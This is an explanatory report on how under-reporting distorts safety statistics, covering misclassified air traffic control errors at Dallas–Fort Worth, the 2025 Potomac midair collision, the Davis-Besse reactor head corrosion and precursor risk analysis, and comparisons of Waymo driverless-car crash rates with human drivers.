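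The facility had three radar sensors, whose readings for the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. Managers often ignored the sensor that fed the controller's screen and chose one that showed the aircraft far enough apart. They also closed cases by saying that controllers and pilots had coordinated before the aircraft came too close, but the recordings showed that the coordination came afterwards.

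To see whether these could be honest mistakes, the investigators checked events that other approach facilities had classified as pilot deviations from March to July 2007. About 3% of those (14 of 533) should have been classified as operational errors, compared with 25% (8 of 32) at Dallas–Fort Worth. The Dallas–Fort Worth figure is based on only eight misclassified cases, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

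Scovel found the evidence of intent compelling but could not identify a specific motive. Two managers said they saw it as their job to find a way within the rules to avoid blaming the controller. The investigators found no order from FAA leaders, and staff pay depended on national targets that one facility could hardly affect. But the quality assurance manager, who checked the classifications, reported to the two managers who had the most to gain from a low count.

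Outside checks failed too. Inspectors made their last unannounced visit in June 2005. After that, they sampled radar data from their own offices and had the facility assess itself. Managers reported "100% compliance", and nobody verified the claim. In August 2007 the FAA named Dallas–Fort Worth its regional large approach facility of the year, an award based partly on the number of errors. The airport had gone more than ten years without a serious accident, so the accident record did not reveal the problem either.

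These events were detected, but the reporting chain failed at attribution. Better detection alone would not have prevented this, because a manager can misclassify an error found by software as easily as one reported by a controller. Scovel therefore recommended both automatic detection and quality assurance staff who did not answer to the facility's managers. The investigation also depended on raw data still being available. The FAA generally destroyed radar data after 45 days, and the investigators could not settle one suspected case because the recording was gone.

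### Automatic alerts and protected reports

The FAA later installed the software, called the Traffic Analysis and Review Program (TARP), in its towers and approach facilities. TARP raises an alert when two aircraft may have lost separation, and someone has to examine the data to see whether they did. In January 2012 the FAA moved this review from the facilities to three regional offices.

The regional offices had 16 investigators for work that at least 300 people had previously done, most likely part-time. The investigators looked only at alerts in which the aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. The FAA estimated that reviewing the data from every facility with TARP would add 600 to 900 reports a day, when the official count was about five operational errors a day. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the reports would include losses of separation that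 pilots had caused. Even so, most of what the software flagged was clearly missing from the official count.

The FAA also tried to make controllers more willing to report errors. In 2008 it began an amnesty programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), according to AVweb's *Controller Mistakes In Dallas Misclassified, Now Forgiven*. Controllers can report errors to it in confidence. A committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials decides whether to accept each report, and the FAA can't discipline anyone on the basis of an accepted report. The committee rejects reports of deliberate violations, gross negligence or crimes.

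The DOT Office of Inspector General found that about half of the events that controllers reported to ATSAP were missing from the FAA's official database. In a capture–recapture analysis, this would put the database's capture probability at around 50%. That estimate is rough, partly because the reports also covered safety problems other than losses of separation. Controllers may also file a protected report because they know that managers have already recorded an error, and this dependence would make the estimate too high.

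### Did controllers make more errors in 2010?

Recorded operational errors rose from 1,234 in the 2009 fiscal year to 1,887 in 2010, an increase of 53%. The FAA attributed most of the rise to better reporting through ATSAP and TARP. The inspector general tested this explanation by looking at the high-altitude centres, where software had been detecting errors in both years.

| Source of the increase | Extra errors in 2010 |
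|---|---|
| High-altitude centres | 136 |
| Reclassified landings in Southern California | 147 |
| All other towers and approach facilities | 370 |
| Total | 653 |

Errors at the centres rose by 39%, from 353 to 489, an increase that is hard to attribute to better detection. The 147 landings were counted as errors because of a change of definition. A Southern California facility had a waiver that let aircraft land side by side at less than the normal distance. The FAA's safety oversight office withdrew the waiver as unsafe and reclassified landings that had taken place under it as errors.

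Without those landings, errors at towers and approach facilities rose from 881 to 1,251, or 42%, barely more than at the centres. If the true trend was the same in both kinds of facility, and the centres' capture probability did not change, better reporting accounts for very little of the increase. Errors in the top two severity categories, which are presumably harder to overlook, rose from 2.44 to 3.32 per million operations, or 36%, which supports the same conclusion.

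The second assumption is doubtful, however. Investigators had acquired better tools for replaying incidents, and the FAA had become stricter about controllers who failed to correct a pilot's wrong repetition of an instruction. Both changes could have raised the count at the centres as well. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Incident Reporting Systems* is closer to the FAA's view and attributes the initial alarm to better data collection. The inspector general concluded only that part of the rise was real. The figures support little more than that, because the FAA had no accurate baseline for the number of losses of separation and nobody could say how large that part was.

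The next year's count looked stable, at 1,895. It left out 157 take-offs and landings at Charlotte, North Carolina, which controllers had allowed while a disabled aircraft stood partly inside the runway's protected area. The FAA first classified these as runway incursions, then reclassified them as non-events. If they had been included, the count would have risen by 9% from the previous year.

In 2011 the FAA also adopted a new measure, the number of high-risk losses of separation per 1,000 total losses. The target was 20 and the result was 24.5. The measure divides by recorded losses, not flights, so it would improve if software merely detected more of the minor ones.

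### Confidential reports to NASA

Controllers and pilots can also report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which is open to cabin crew, mechanics and others in aviation. The FAA and NASA set it up in 1976, and NASA runs it so that people can report without identifying themselves to the FAA, which regulates them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, describes how the system handles reports in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Experts screen each report and warn the relevant organisations of any critical hazard. Analysts then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details, and code the result for a public database.

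FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports in enforcement action, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA can still act on evidence about the same event from other sources.

NASA warns users of the database not to use the number of reports to infer how common a problem is. Reporting is voluntary, so the number can rise when more people hear of the system or want its protection. Like reports from hospital staff, these reports are more useful for learning how things go wrong, as the ones from Washington show.

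### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the river that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying at the permitted 200 feet over the eastern bank would have been about 75 feet below an aeroplane on the normal approach, and closer if it flew further out over the water.

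After the accident, the NTSB collected the records of close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The yearly averages below cover different periods.

| Record | Period | Events | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | about 4,700 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | about 26 |
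| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Mandatory reports by controllers | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 |
| Voluntary reports by controllers (ATSAP) | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2 |
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |

The 15,214 encounters include the 85 very close ones. Airline pilots also filed 85 reports, but the match is a coincidence. Commercial aircraft made 944,179 take-offs and landings in the period the radar figures cover. One in 62 involved one of the 15,214 encounters, and about one in 11,000 involved a very close one (the NTSB printed the latter rate as 0.004%, but it should be 0.009%).

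Not all of these encounters were errors. Controllers near the airport often used visual separation, in which a pilot who can see the other aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it, and the radar data don't show when this applied. But even if every mandatory report had concerned one of the closest encounters, controllers would have reported fewer than a third of them, assuming the yearly rates held steady.

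Collisions alone could not have revealed the danger in time. By the rule of three, 944,179 operations without a collision put the upper limit on the collision rate at about 3 per million operations, which at this airport means nearly one collision a year. Including earlier decades would lower the limit, but would require assuming that traffic and routes had stayed much the same. Near misses were therefore the most useful evidence available.

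### Why the data did not lead to action

The FAA monitored collision risk at Reagan National, and its figures looked reassuring. One indicator came from the collision warning system in airliners, which alerts pilots to nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, instructs them to climb or descend. Between February 2020 and February 2025, the system issued 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257.

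However, the system does not give these instructions below about 900 feet, where landing aircraft crossed the helicopter route. It gives the milder alerts below that height, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them for safety analysis. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, required its pilots to report instructions but not alerts. So the indicator could look good partly because it missed the most dangerous part of the approach. The FAA's national analyses also combined all traffic at each airport, which hid any risk specific to helicopters.

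Radar recorded close encounters whether or not anyone reported them, but nobody routinely counted them. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter and that its first and later estimates for the NTSB conflicted. After the accident, CBS News used FAA data to count 687 occasions in 52 months on which helicopters on missions like the Black Hawk's came within 1,000 feet of other aircraft.

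The army knew even less, because it did not monitor flight data from its helicopters for safety. Defence department policy required this monitoring, but the programme had no funding. Radar data for January 2024 to January 2025 show that 49% of helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of Route 4 exceeded the height limit at least once. The battalion's five near-miss reports in the year before the accident concerned three wildlife strikes, some open drive shaft covers and an off-duty event. Inspectors rated the battalion's safety management 94% compliant in November 2024.

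The evidence so far supports the view that data can exist without anyone measuring performance, but people also knew about the danger without a better measure. In May 2013 an airliner heading for the same runway had to abort its landing to avoid a helicopter, in what The Air Current calls a nearly identical scenario. A local working group later proposed changes to Route 4, but the FAA did not adopt them. FedScoop quotes the NTSB's finding that the FAA's air traffic organisation had "multiple opportunities to identify the risk".

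The few reports that pilots and controllers did file described much of what later went wrong, including helicopters above their permitted height, controllers handling helicopters and aeroplanes at the same time, and conflicts on the approach to runway 33. In April 2024 an airline crew reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that nobody had warned them about, and asked for better separation from the river traffic. Such reports were easy to overlook, since the 90 mandatory reports of close calls were among 172,518 reports that controllers filed about the airport's airspace.

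Some people may also have been discouraged from reporting. A former quality control specialist at the airport's tower told the NTSB that losses of separation were common and mostly went unreported, because managers thought reports made the facility "look bad". She said she suffered retaliation for raising safety problems. The NTSB found that staff feared retaliation, although the tower's operations manager described its safety culture as "robust".

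### What has changed since the collision

The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the accident, removed the relevant section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, and later removed the whole route. These steps took away a known hazard but did not end close encounters. On 1 May 2025, another Black Hawk and an airliner came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically near the airport, according to Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*. The FAA also checked every helicopter chart in the country and planned to finish the necessary updates by 29 October 2026.

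Progress on measurement has been slower. The army changed its reporting system so that every report goes to the unit's safety officer, who has to respond. The actions the FAA had reported to the NTSB by January 2026 mainly concerned routes, charts and the procedures for changing them. They did not include a standard definition of a close encounter. The FAA also still had no date for national use of a process for analysing groups of risky encounters, which it first tried in 2022 and withdrew after three months. In April 2025 the FAA published a study of helicopter routes around the country that used radar data, cockpit warnings and near-collision reports. The study left out Reagan National, which was to have a separate review. As far as the NTSB knew in January 2026, the FAA had not completed that review.

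## Nuclear power: good indicators at a plant close to failure

Aircraft near Washington came too close to each other often enough for investigators to count the encounters. Core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt, is the accident nuclear regulators most want to prevent, but it is too rare to count. About 100 American reactors have run for the past 25 years without it. By the rule of three, those 2,500 reactor-years put the upper limit on the rate of core damage at 1.2 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The estimated rate for one plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, was 6 per 100,000 reactor-years, about one-twentieth of that limit. Confirming that estimate from accident-free operation alone would take the whole American fleet about 500 years.

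The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore judges plants by other evidence. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The year before, the NRC had placed the plant in its best performance category.

### How the NRC judges a plant

Since April 2000 the NRC has rated plants under its Reactor Oversight Process, based mainly on performance indicators and on what inspectors find on site. The indicators include the rate at which cooling water leaks from the reactor system. Plants collect and report these figures themselves, following instructions from NEI (2001), the industry's trade association. NRC inspectors check some of them, and in 2002 the NRC found errors at two plants large enough to change an indicator's rating. Each indicator and inspection finding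 gets a colour, from Green (the least serious) through White and Yellow to Red. A plant with only Green results gets the routine "baseline" inspections, while worse results lead to extra ones.

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of core damage itself. They start with an event such as a broken pipe and draw a tree of what could follow, with a branch wherever a safety system might work or fail. They multiply the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that path, then add up the results for all the paths that end in core damage. This replaces one rate that nobody can measure with many that are easier to estimate. For instance, the Davis-Besse model assumes that one cooling pump fails to start 1.5 times in 1,000 attempts, which engineers could check with a few thousand starts.

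Failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Two such pumps would then both fail about twice in a million attempts, but a shared cause, such as a maintenance error, can disable both. Engineers add an allowance for shared causes, which can be far larger than the probability of independent failures. For the Davis-Besse pumps that remove leftover heat from the reactor, the allowance was 54 in a million.

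The NRC also studies precursors, events that completed part of a path to an accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two measures. If an accident sequence began, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that it would have ended in core damage given what had failed. If a fault existed for a while without starting one, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage during that time. The NRC calls a precursor significant if the result is at least 1 in 1,000.

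Oak Ridge National Laboratory started this work in the summer of 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Analysts begin with the event reports that plants must send to the NRC. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 such reports for 2024. Analysts screened out 141 of them and studied the other 24.

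### The hole in the reactor lid

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, from September 2002, gives the fullest account of the case. In a reactor of this type, the cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. About 69 metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid, or vessel head, to let in the control rods. If a nozzle cracks, water escapes, flashes to steam and leaves boric acid behind. In wet conditions, the acid can quickly corrode the head's carbon steel.

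In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown in spring 2002. The NRC prepared an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

The inspection found cracks. On 5 March, as workers withdrew the machine they had used to repair one nozzle, the nozzle tipped sideways. The surrounding steel should have held it in place, but a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches went through the 6.63-inch-thick head to the stainless steel lining. The lining, which was meant to prevent corrosion, had been holding back water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

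The owner concluded that the nozzle had probably leaked for six to eight years. The task force estimated that the corrosion began around 1996. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* classifies the event as a near miss and attributes the discovery of the cavity to chance, because the workers were looking for cracks in nozzles, not missing steel.

### Six years of warning signs

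The plant had recorded many symptoms of the leak.

| Symptom | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Boric acid on the head | Growing deposits at the 1996, 1998 and 2000 shutdowns, increasingly red or brown | Removed some and blamed old leaks from joints above the head |
| Boric acid on the air coolers | A coating that reduced cooling | Cleaned the coolers 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001 |
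| Clogged filters in radiation monitors | Boric acid and iron oxide, which is rust | Changed the filters, moved the sampling points and installed air filters |
| Water lost from an unknown source | A roughly tenfold rise in late 1998 | Repaired one suspected source in 1999, after which the loss stayed above its old level |

Staff had detected the symptoms but attributed them to the wrong causes. The joints above the head had leaked for years and were a plausible source of the deposits, but between 1994 and 1998 they leaked little or not at all while the deposits grew. Staff took the deposits' brown colour as a sign of age, when it should have suggested rusting steel. In 1996 an engineer reported that the inspection had covered only 50–60% of the head. The report stayed open for nearly three years, and staff closed it partly because they assumed that dry boric acid would do no harm.

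The radiation monitors meant to detect leaks went out of service hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002 because the leak was clogging them. In 1999 the owner asked the NRC to relax the rule that could force a shutdown when monitors were unavailable, and the NRC agreed. By then, cleaning the coolers had become so routine that an engineer requested the next cleaning as soon as one was finished.

During the spring 2000 shutdown, some of the people filming the reactor head were astonished by "mountains" of boric acid. A report with photographs estimated that 15 gallons of it had come out through openings around the head. Staff washed the head but left deposits near the centre, and the task force found no sign that anyone then checked the steel there for corrosion.

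### What the indicators showed

Davis-Besse's leakage indicator was always Green after the new system began in April 2000. It measured water lost from unknown sources and would have turned White at 0.5 gallons per minute, half the legal limit. Leakage had reached 0.8 gallons per minute in 1999, which under the new rules would have triggered an extra inspection to find the cause. The indicator therefore had some value, but much of the 1999 leakage probably came from a safety valve, which the plant then repaired. Leakage fell below 0.3 gallons per minute, which was well inside the Green band but still three to five times the plant's average for 1995 to 1998.

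A lower threshold might have caught that increase, but leaks too small for the plants' instruments to measure directly can do serious damage. In tests that simulated leaking nozzles, such leaks corroded steel at up to four inches a year. Some NRC staff knew of these results, but most did not.

Inspection findings were no more informative. Inspectors recorded many Green findings at Davis-Besse under the new system, but none concerned the leak or boric acid. In its 2001 assessment, the NRC told the owner that the plant had "fully met all cornerstone objectives", where cornerstones are the areas of safety that the system covers.

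The NRC's inspectors had most of the information needed to work out what was happening. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 discussed the leakage, and one identified the rust on the filters. But the summary table that managers used to assess the plant had only two entries from those reports, both praising the plant's response. The senior inspector based at the plant knew in 2000 that there was boric acid on the head, but he thought it insignificant and did not tell his supervisor. A plant can produce thousands of reports in a year, and a team that visited in 2001 saw only a one-line description of the report about the 15 gallons and did not select it.

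The plant's good reputation also reduced the chance that anyone would investigate further. Regional managers were concentrating on plants with known problems. The NRC's procedure for inspecting how plants controlled boric acid was optional, and inspectors had used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. The agency cancelled it for lack of use in September 2001, six months before the discovery.

### How the NRC calculated a risk of 6 in 1,000

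NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated how close Davis-Besse had come to core damage in the year before the damaged reactor head was discovered. It covers the head and two faults that the plant found later. Debris could block the sump, the pit from which emergency pumps draw water once their tank is empty, and debris in this water would wreck the high-pressure pumps. The pump defect and some of the sump's problems dated from the plant's construction, but nobody had noticed them in operation because the plant would need this equipment only after a serious leak.

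The table shows the largest contributions. A "break" is a sudden loss of cooling water.

| Break | Chance in the year | What else must go wrong | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.026 | The sump clogs (0.2) and the pumps can't cope (0.8) | 0.0042 |
| Medium | 0.015 | The high-pressure pumps fail (certain) and operators don't cool the reactor quickly (0.06) | 0.0009 |
| Medium | 0.015 | The sump clogs (0.03) and the pumps can't cope (0.5) | 0.0002 |
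| Small | 0.17 | The high-pressure pumps fail (certain) and operators don't cool the reactor (0.001) | 0.0002 |

With the smaller paths added, the total conditional probability is 0.0062. Subtracting the plant's normal risk of 0.00006 leaves an increase of 0.0061, or about 6 in 1,000. Based on the first column, the reactor would also have had about a one in five chance of some kind of break during that year.

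The chance of a break was estimated from expert judgement and simulation rather than by counting breaks. Experts judged how large the cavity might have been a year earlier and how long the flaw had existed. Analysts then simulated many possible histories of the cavity's growth and checked in which ones the lining would have burst. The sump figures also rest on expert judgement. Risk models had long used 5 in 100,000 as the chance of a clogged sump, a value from a 1989 study, while the new analysis used 1 in 5 for a large break at Davis-Besse. The analysts assumed that operators could not clear a clogged sump, since there was no path for flushing water back through it. In theory, operators could have switched the emergency pumps back to drawing from the tank, but the analysts left this out because the plant had no procedure for it.

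The NRC could not calculate a proper margin of error for its estimate of 6 in 1,000, so it varied the assumptions instead. Realistic assumptions gave estimates from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. The event counts as significant at either end of that range, but 6 in 1,000 is only a rough estimate.

The damaged head alone added about 6 in 10,000 to the risk, the sump about 1 in a million and the pumps about 3 in a million. Together they added ten times the sum of those figures, because the damaged head made a break likely and the other two faults disabled the equipment that would have dealt with it. An assessment that rated each fault separately, as the coloured findings do, would miss most of the risk.

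### Strengths and limits of precursor analysis

Precursor analysis is useful because it gets information from a record with no accidents. The absence of core damage at Davis-Besse was equally consistent with an annual risk of 6 in 100,000 and one a hundred times greater. The analysis distinguished between the two and showed which faults contributed most to the risk. It also gives regulators about two dozen events a year to study, even when there are no accidents.

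However, the programme can cover only events that somebody noticed. If the nozzle had not tipped, the programme would have had nothing to analyse, and the national figures would have left out the risk from the plant's reactor head, as they did while the leak was growing. A low number of precursors is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a low number of incidents. The programme is also slow. Its final analysis of Davis-Besse appeared almost three years after the discovery.

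The second limit is that the model covers only failures that analysts thought of and included. The same document gives an added risk of about 6 in a million for a case comparable to letting the plant run six weeks past the deadline, but this counts only the danger that a cracked nozzle might break off. Over a full year, the risk from that danger alone is 5 in 100,000, and including the cavity makes it twelve times as high.

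In 1993 the industry examined whether leaking nozzles could corrode a cavity in a vessel head, and concluded that inspectors would see the boric acid long before the damage became dangerous. The NRC agreed. Both assumed a capture probability close to 1, and neither checked it. Plant staff saw the acid at three successive shutdowns, but nobody recognised what it meant.

### Reactor oversight in 2026

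According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, the task force made 51 recommendations and senior NRC managers endorsed all but two. The recommendations included regular inspection of boric acid programmes and better leakage indicators. The NRC kept the Reactor Oversight Process, and in March 2026 it approved revisions to the process that Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) calls the most substantial since 2000.

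The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the reduction in baseline inspection hours at 38%, including changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security. Morgan Lewis gives about 38% for safety inspections and 50% for security. The NRC justifies the cuts by citing the industry's improved performance and new technology. The cuts also follow a 2025 executive order from President Trump. The commission also changed the test for whether a finding is important enough to document.

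Critics fear that plants will increasingly police themselves. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has…*, quotes an NRC employee: "We have found stuff the plants did not find." Officials told her that the cuts would not affect the inspectors based at each plant. At Davis-Besse, the resident inspectors already had the crucial facts and failed to connect them, so the case does not settle the argument about inspection hours. But the task force thought that focused inspections of the symptoms might have found the cavity, and shorter inspections leave less time to investigate a puzzling symptom.

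Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* reports that 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category and five in the second. Davis-Besse was also in the top category when it was close to failure, so the rating is weak evidence about slow damage that no indicator measures. The NRC (2026) rated itself red on completing baseline inspections in 2025, which it blamed on the government shutdown late that year.

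Inspection findings will be harder to compare over time. If they fell in proportion to inspection hours, a plant that used to have 100 would now have 62 without becoming any safer, and the new documentation test could change the number again. The NRC has told its staff to assess the combined effect of these and other regulatory changes, with a target date of December 2028. More changes may come before then. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal on licensing and safety oversight, which the NRC hopes to finalize around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

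## Driverless cars and driver assistance: comparing with an under-reported human record

Unlike reactor core damage, car crashes are common enough that a company can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers after a few years of operation. Driverless cars probably have better data on incident rates than any other use of AI. The cars log every mile and record collisions with their sensors, and US law requires companies to report crashes. The human crash rate is often the weak point of the comparison, because drivers leave many crashes unreported.

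Engineers grade vehicle automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. Level 4 systems do all the driving under certain conditions and need no human supervision. Waymo runs Level 4 taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities.

### What companies must report

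The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The order requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the rules from 16 June 2025. The table compares the new rules with the earlier ones described in NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

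| Crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or harm to a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Airbag deployment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | Report within five days, but not for Level 2 |
| Any other damage, Level 3 and above | Report monthly, however small the damage | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car struck something |

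The main change to the count is that companies no longer have to report minor damage when another vehicle runs into an automated car. The number of reports could therefore fall after June 2025 even if safety does not improve.

Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA has announced plans for a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*.

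These penalties give companies more reason to disclose the crashes they know about but do little to help them detect others. A company has to report a crash only once it has "notice" of it, which can come from the vehicle, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit.

NHTSA set up its crash-reporting order to find safety defects. Companies don't have to report their mileage under it, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies don't, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Without that mileage, those companies' crash counts can't be converted into crash rates.

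### The mileage needed to show a low death rate

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 95% confidence and the binomial distribution.

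The method is the one behind the rule of three, solved for the distance instead of the rate. At the human death rate *r*, the chance of a clean record over *n* miles, (1 − *r*)^*n*, falls to 5% when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

If the cars had one fatal crash, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than setting an upper limit on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

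Strigini, who worked with Littlewood on software reliability, defended the calculation in a discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). He thought the conclusion was right if accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the system nor its use changes.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. At the average American rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. But that average includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's safety comparison covers city streets. Waymo has also changed its software many times, so its total mileage combines different versions. The company doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage still too low to detect a difference in the areas where it drives.

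### Correcting the benchmark

Injuries and minor crashes are common enough to compare, but many are missing from police records. Driverless cars look more dangerous by comparison when human drivers fail to report crashes, whereas hospitals and air traffic controllers that fail to record incidents make their own service look safer than it is.

The usual correction for under-reporting comes from *The economic and societal impact of motor vehicle crashes, 2019* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a report for NHTSA. Waymo cites it for the estimate that police never record about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property. Elsewhere on the same page, Waymo cites the report for figures of 31.9% and 69.7%, so the discrepancy is only in the figure for damage-only crashes.

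Suppose police records show 2.0 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and a driverless fleet that records every crash has 2.2. The fleet's rate appears to be 10% higher. But if the police record only 68% of human injury crashes, the true human rate is 2.0 / 0.68 = 2.94, and the fleet's rate is 25% lower. The next table shows how the result changes with the share of human crashes missing from the record.

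| Share missing | Corrected human rate | Fleet at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 10% worse |
| 9% | 2.20 | No difference |
| 32% | 2.94 | 25% better |
| 60% | 5.00 | 56% better |
| 70% | 6.67 | 67% better |

The fleet is safer than human drivers only if the police miss more than about 9% of human drivers' crashes, so the result here depends entirely on the correction for under-reporting. Mistakenly applying the 60% correction for damage-only crashes to injury crashes would more than double the fleet's apparent advantage.

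The fleet's own record needs the same scrutiny. If *p*ₕ is the capture probability for human crashes and *p*ₛ the one for the system's crashes, then

true ratio of system to human rate = recorded ratio × *p*ₕ / *p*ₛ.

In the example, the recorded ratio is 1.1 and *p*ₕ is 0.68. The fleet is 25% better than human drivers if *p*ₛ is 1, but worse if the company records less than about 75% of its own injury crashes. Correcting only the human record is fair only when there is good evidence that the company misses very few of them.

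A national correction may also be wrong for a particular city, as Waymo acknowledges. Waymo also says it can't easily calculate a margin of error for the 32% because that estimate combines several sources. These included consumer surveys and observation inside cars, according to *NHTSA*, a notice from Colorado's transport department (CDOT).

Even with complete records, a benchmark can use the wrong unit. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless fleet's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. A fleet with a rate of 3.0 would be about 10% better than human drivers, but would look nearly 60% worse if compared with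 the first figure. The human baseline of about 2.1 per million miles in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) is also a rate of crashes, not crashed vehicles.

### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's researchers published their latest peer-reviewed comparison, covering 56.7 million driverless miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers. Waymo has since applied the same methods to the 271.3 million miles driven by June 2026. The crash counts below are calculated from the differences it published, and the 95% ranges are approximate and allow for chance only in Waymo's counts.

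| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The human figures come from police records for the counties where Waymo drives, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars spend more time, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. It applies the 32% correction only to the any-injury benchmark. It leaves the others uncorrected because nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported, so those benchmarks may understate the human rate.

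Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The correction changes the size of Waymo's advantage but not its direction, unlike in the invented example. For Waymo to be no better than human drivers, its reports would have to include only about 18% of its injury crashes, or 26% if police records include every injury crash involving human drivers. That is unlikely, because the cars have many cameras and their operator is legally required to report crashes.

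The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on a count of only three, so a few missing police reports could change it noticeably. Waymo counts a crash in this category only after obtaining a police report that confirms the severity, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one in time. If five unknown cases turned out to be serious, the count would rise to eight and the reduction would fall to 86%, which would still be a large improvement.

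The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) cites an IIHS finding that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, so the other vehicle probably hit the Waymo in most of these crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and its figures don't show how often a driverless car's unexpected braking contributed.

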